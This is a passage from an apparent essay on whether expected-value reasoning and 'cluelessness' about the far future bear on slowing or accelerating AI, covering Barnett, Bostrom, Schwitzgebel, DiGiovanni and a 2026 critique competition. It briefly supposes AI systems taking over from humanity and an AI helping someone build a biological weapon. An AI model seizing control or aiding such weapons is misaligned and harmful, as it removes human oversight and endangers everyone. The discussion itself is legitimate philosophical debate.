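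The commenter David Denkenberger objected that a universe run by AI would almost certainly not be exactly as valuable as one run by people, and even a tiny difference is enormous on that scale. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now probably only postpones the loss of human control, so the relevant difference is a limited period of human rule, not the whole future. Denkenberger thought the eventual loss of control was likely but not certain. If there is even a 1% chance that human control would last a billion years, preventing a takeover adds an expected ten million years of it.

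Denkenberger is right that even a small chance of keeping control is enough to make the stakes astronomical. He would still call them astronomical if the probability of eventually losing control were as high as 99.9999999%. But at that level, the argument depends on the kind of tiny probability that earlier made extreme bets hard to evaluate. Whether replacement by AI would be bad in the long run also depends on whether the AI systems would be conscious. And not every disaster would lead to replacement. Toby Tremlett pointed out in the comments that an AI too weak to sustain itself might help someone make a biological weapon that killed everyone, and the AI would then soon stop running too.

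A more basic problem with using Barnett's argument against steering is that extinction within a few decades is itself a near-term effect. Barnett recognises this, and would delay AI by a year to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by ten years to reduce it by one point. He estimates that a ten-year delay would lose nearly a billion lives. Even with Bostrom's lower count of daily deaths, a one-point reduction justifies a delay of only about 16 months if AI would have prevented all those deaths.

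The disagreement is therefore about how much a delay would achieve. Barnett thinks very little, because planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use and repeated repair. Like Gans's case for learning through use, this argument applies much better to failures that people can survive.

Anyone who refuses to count distant harms must also refuse to count distant benefits. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, wrote that you can't "claim cluelessness on the harms and then assume the benefits are guaranteed." He noted that drugs take at least seven years or so to win approval, and that researchers spent about half a century developing the current weight-loss drugs. A reader who mostly agreed with Barnett suggested that the amount of change, rather than the number of years, limits prediction. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, we might predict only a few years ahead, less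 time than a new drug needs.

Bostrom's break-even risk of 97% counts all 1,400 years that people might live after a successful launch. If we count only the next 50 years, and assume a constant yearly death rate in each case, people can expect to live about 49 of those years after a successful launch and 28.5 without one. The break-even risk then falls to about 42%. Most of the case for taking a very large risk to gain longer lives therefore depends on centuries that nobody can forecast.

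The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further than Barnett about the distant future. In *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024), he argues that we shouldn't try to estimate how our actions will affect the world more than a billion years from now. Philosophers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute had told him that one can make such estimates humbly and give them little weight, but he replies that it is better not to make them at all.

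One of Schwitzgebel's reasons is that the estimates take effort. If thinking about the distant future is worth only a quadrillionth of a life, as one of his calculations suggests, it may not justify a millisecond of anyone's time. The estimates can also add errors, as a horoscope might. Someone who consults a horoscope after deciding on ordinary evidence will either keep her decision or move away from her best judgement. Even if the horoscope contained some real information, she would probably give it far too much weight. Finally, he worries that such thinking makes it easier to rationalise what one already wants to do.

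These are good reasons to distrust a billion-year calculation that overturns a decision that otherwise seems clear. But he reaches his figure of a quadrillionth partly by assuming that our actions have almost no predictable effect that far ahead, which longtermists deny in the case of extinction. His objection also doesn't apply to ordinary efforts to reduce AI risk, because he is willing to consider an action's consequences over the next thousand years, and those include the deaths AI might cause this century.

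### When nobody can say whether an action helps

The policy in the example was worth adopting on the assumption that it had a 55% chance of helping. If 45% is just as easy to defend, the expected change could be anything from a gain of 0.3 units to a loss of 0.3, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

In 2000 James Lenman pointed out that even small acts affect who meets whom and which children are born, so their consequences spread over centuries in ways nobody can foresee. Hilary Greaves later argued that we can reasonably ignore unknown effects that seem equally likely to be good or bad. She contrasted these with cases where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions. Saving children from malaria, for example, may change population growth, politics and the environment, and it is unclear how to add up these effects. Andreas Mogensen argued that a donor who can't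 assign precise probabilities to such effects may be unable to say that a malaria charity does more good than one that achieves far less for people today.

DiGiovanni (2026) gives a recent version of the argument in *Cluelessness*. It concerns impartial altruists, people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. He says that to prefer one action to another on those grounds, you need a reason to think you would find its total consequences better if you could add them all up. He argues that we understand the consequences too vaguely to have such a reason, partly because there are important possibilities nobody has thought of. He concludes that an impartial altruist has no grounds for preferring any action to any other.

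Even if this conclusion is right, people can still value honesty or compassion, and those values can guide them when they know nothing about the total consequences. But the conclusion would remove a common reason for working on AI risk, which is that this work does the most good over the whole future.

DiGiovanni rejects the obvious reply that the effects we haven't thought of should cancel out because we don't know whether they are good or bad. He argues that not knowing the balance is different from knowing that it is even. He adds that discovering a new consequence would change our view of the others, which shows that the balance wasn't exact. This second argument is weak, because 50% is a reasonable probability for heads before a coin lands, even though seeing the result would change it. His first argument is harder to dismiss, because someone who insists on an exact balance needs a reason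 to prefer it to a slight tilt in either direction.

Others reply that our hunches are probably at least slightly better than chance, and that this is enough to make steering worthwhile. In the example, a 51% chance of helping would still gain 0.06 units on average. DiGiovanni responds that we have no direct evidence that hunches about total consequences are better than chance, and that these hunches may mostly reflect which possibilities happened to occur to us.

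Another common worry is that the argument would also undermine everyday decisions, since even they have consequences nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni says we can trust our judgement if we understand how an action works and have succeeded in similar cases. Ordinary choices often meet this standard, but attempts to improve the whole future don't. People who make such attempts have repeatedly found that an apparently good plan was bad because of something they hadn't considered.

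In August 2026, an online forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, ran a competition for the best criticism of this argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it attracted 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and another researcher, Jesse Clifton. They found promising ideas in the winning essays, but none significantly changed their minds. They did not award a larger prize of up to $50,000.

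Elliott Thornley's winning essay shows that someone who refuses to weigh rival views can still rule out some options. Suppose a pause is worth 10 and acceleration 0 on one view, the values are reversed on the other, and a half-hearted compromise is worth 4 on both. Tossing a coin between a pause and acceleration has an expected value of 5 on either view, so we can reject the compromise without judging which view is more likely. Clifton thought the argument was neat but doubted that people could identify such options in practice, and he pointed out that an action that is best on one defensible view may be terrible on another. The argument also doesn't settle whether to pause or accelerate.

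Magnus Vinding, one of two runners-up, objects to treating preference as all or nothing. Suppose the policy's chance of helping could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, giving it an expected value of between −0.3 and 0.9 units. Under a strict rule, there is no reason to adopt it, because one end of the range is below zero. If the lowest value rose to just above zero, there would be a firm case for adopting it under the same rule. Vinding proposes measuring how strongly the range favours an action. In one version, he subtracts one option's midpoint from the other's and divides the result by the sum of the two ranges' half-widths. Compared with doing nothing, the policy scores 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

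This seems a reasonable way to treat a range that leans in one direction. It gives no guidance if the chance of helping runs from 45% to 55%, because the midpoint and the score are then both zero. Clifton worried more generally that people can't say where such ranges begin and end, so even the degree of preference may be unclear.

The other runner-up, writing as "Impartial Partially", defended a form of bracketing, which means deciding based on the consequences we aren't clueless about. In this form, we consider how an action would affect each person and set aside anyone for whom we can't tell whether it would help or harm. A child who gets a malaria net is clearly better off, which counts in favour of the net. Any plausible morality needs something like this. According to *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, one judge thought every plausible view would have us save two drowning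 children rather than one, and wanted an explanation of why that doesn't bring cluelessness back. DiGiovanni found the essay persuasive about which form of bracketing is best, but doubted that it would settle many choices. A donation to fight malaria probably makes some people in the distant future better off and others worse off, and we don't know how those effects compare.

Bracketing would still suit most people's reasons for caring about AI risk. A parent who wants her children to survive the next 30 years needs to know whether a safety test makes their deaths less likely, not how it will affect the universe. That question is much smaller, and for some actions the answer seems clear enough. Testing a system before release, and holding it back if it fails, is considerably more likely to lower the risk than to raise it. A national pause that rivals might ignore is harder to judge, and two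 careful people could reasonably put its chance of helping at 45% and 55%.

If neither figure has better support, the objection holds for that policy, and calculating expected value won't show that the policy is worth adopting. But the objection doesn't support acceleration either. Someone who can't tell whether slowing down would make people safer also can't tell whether speeding up would, so she has to look for evidence that favors one figure over the other, or choose on other grounds, such as whether the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it.
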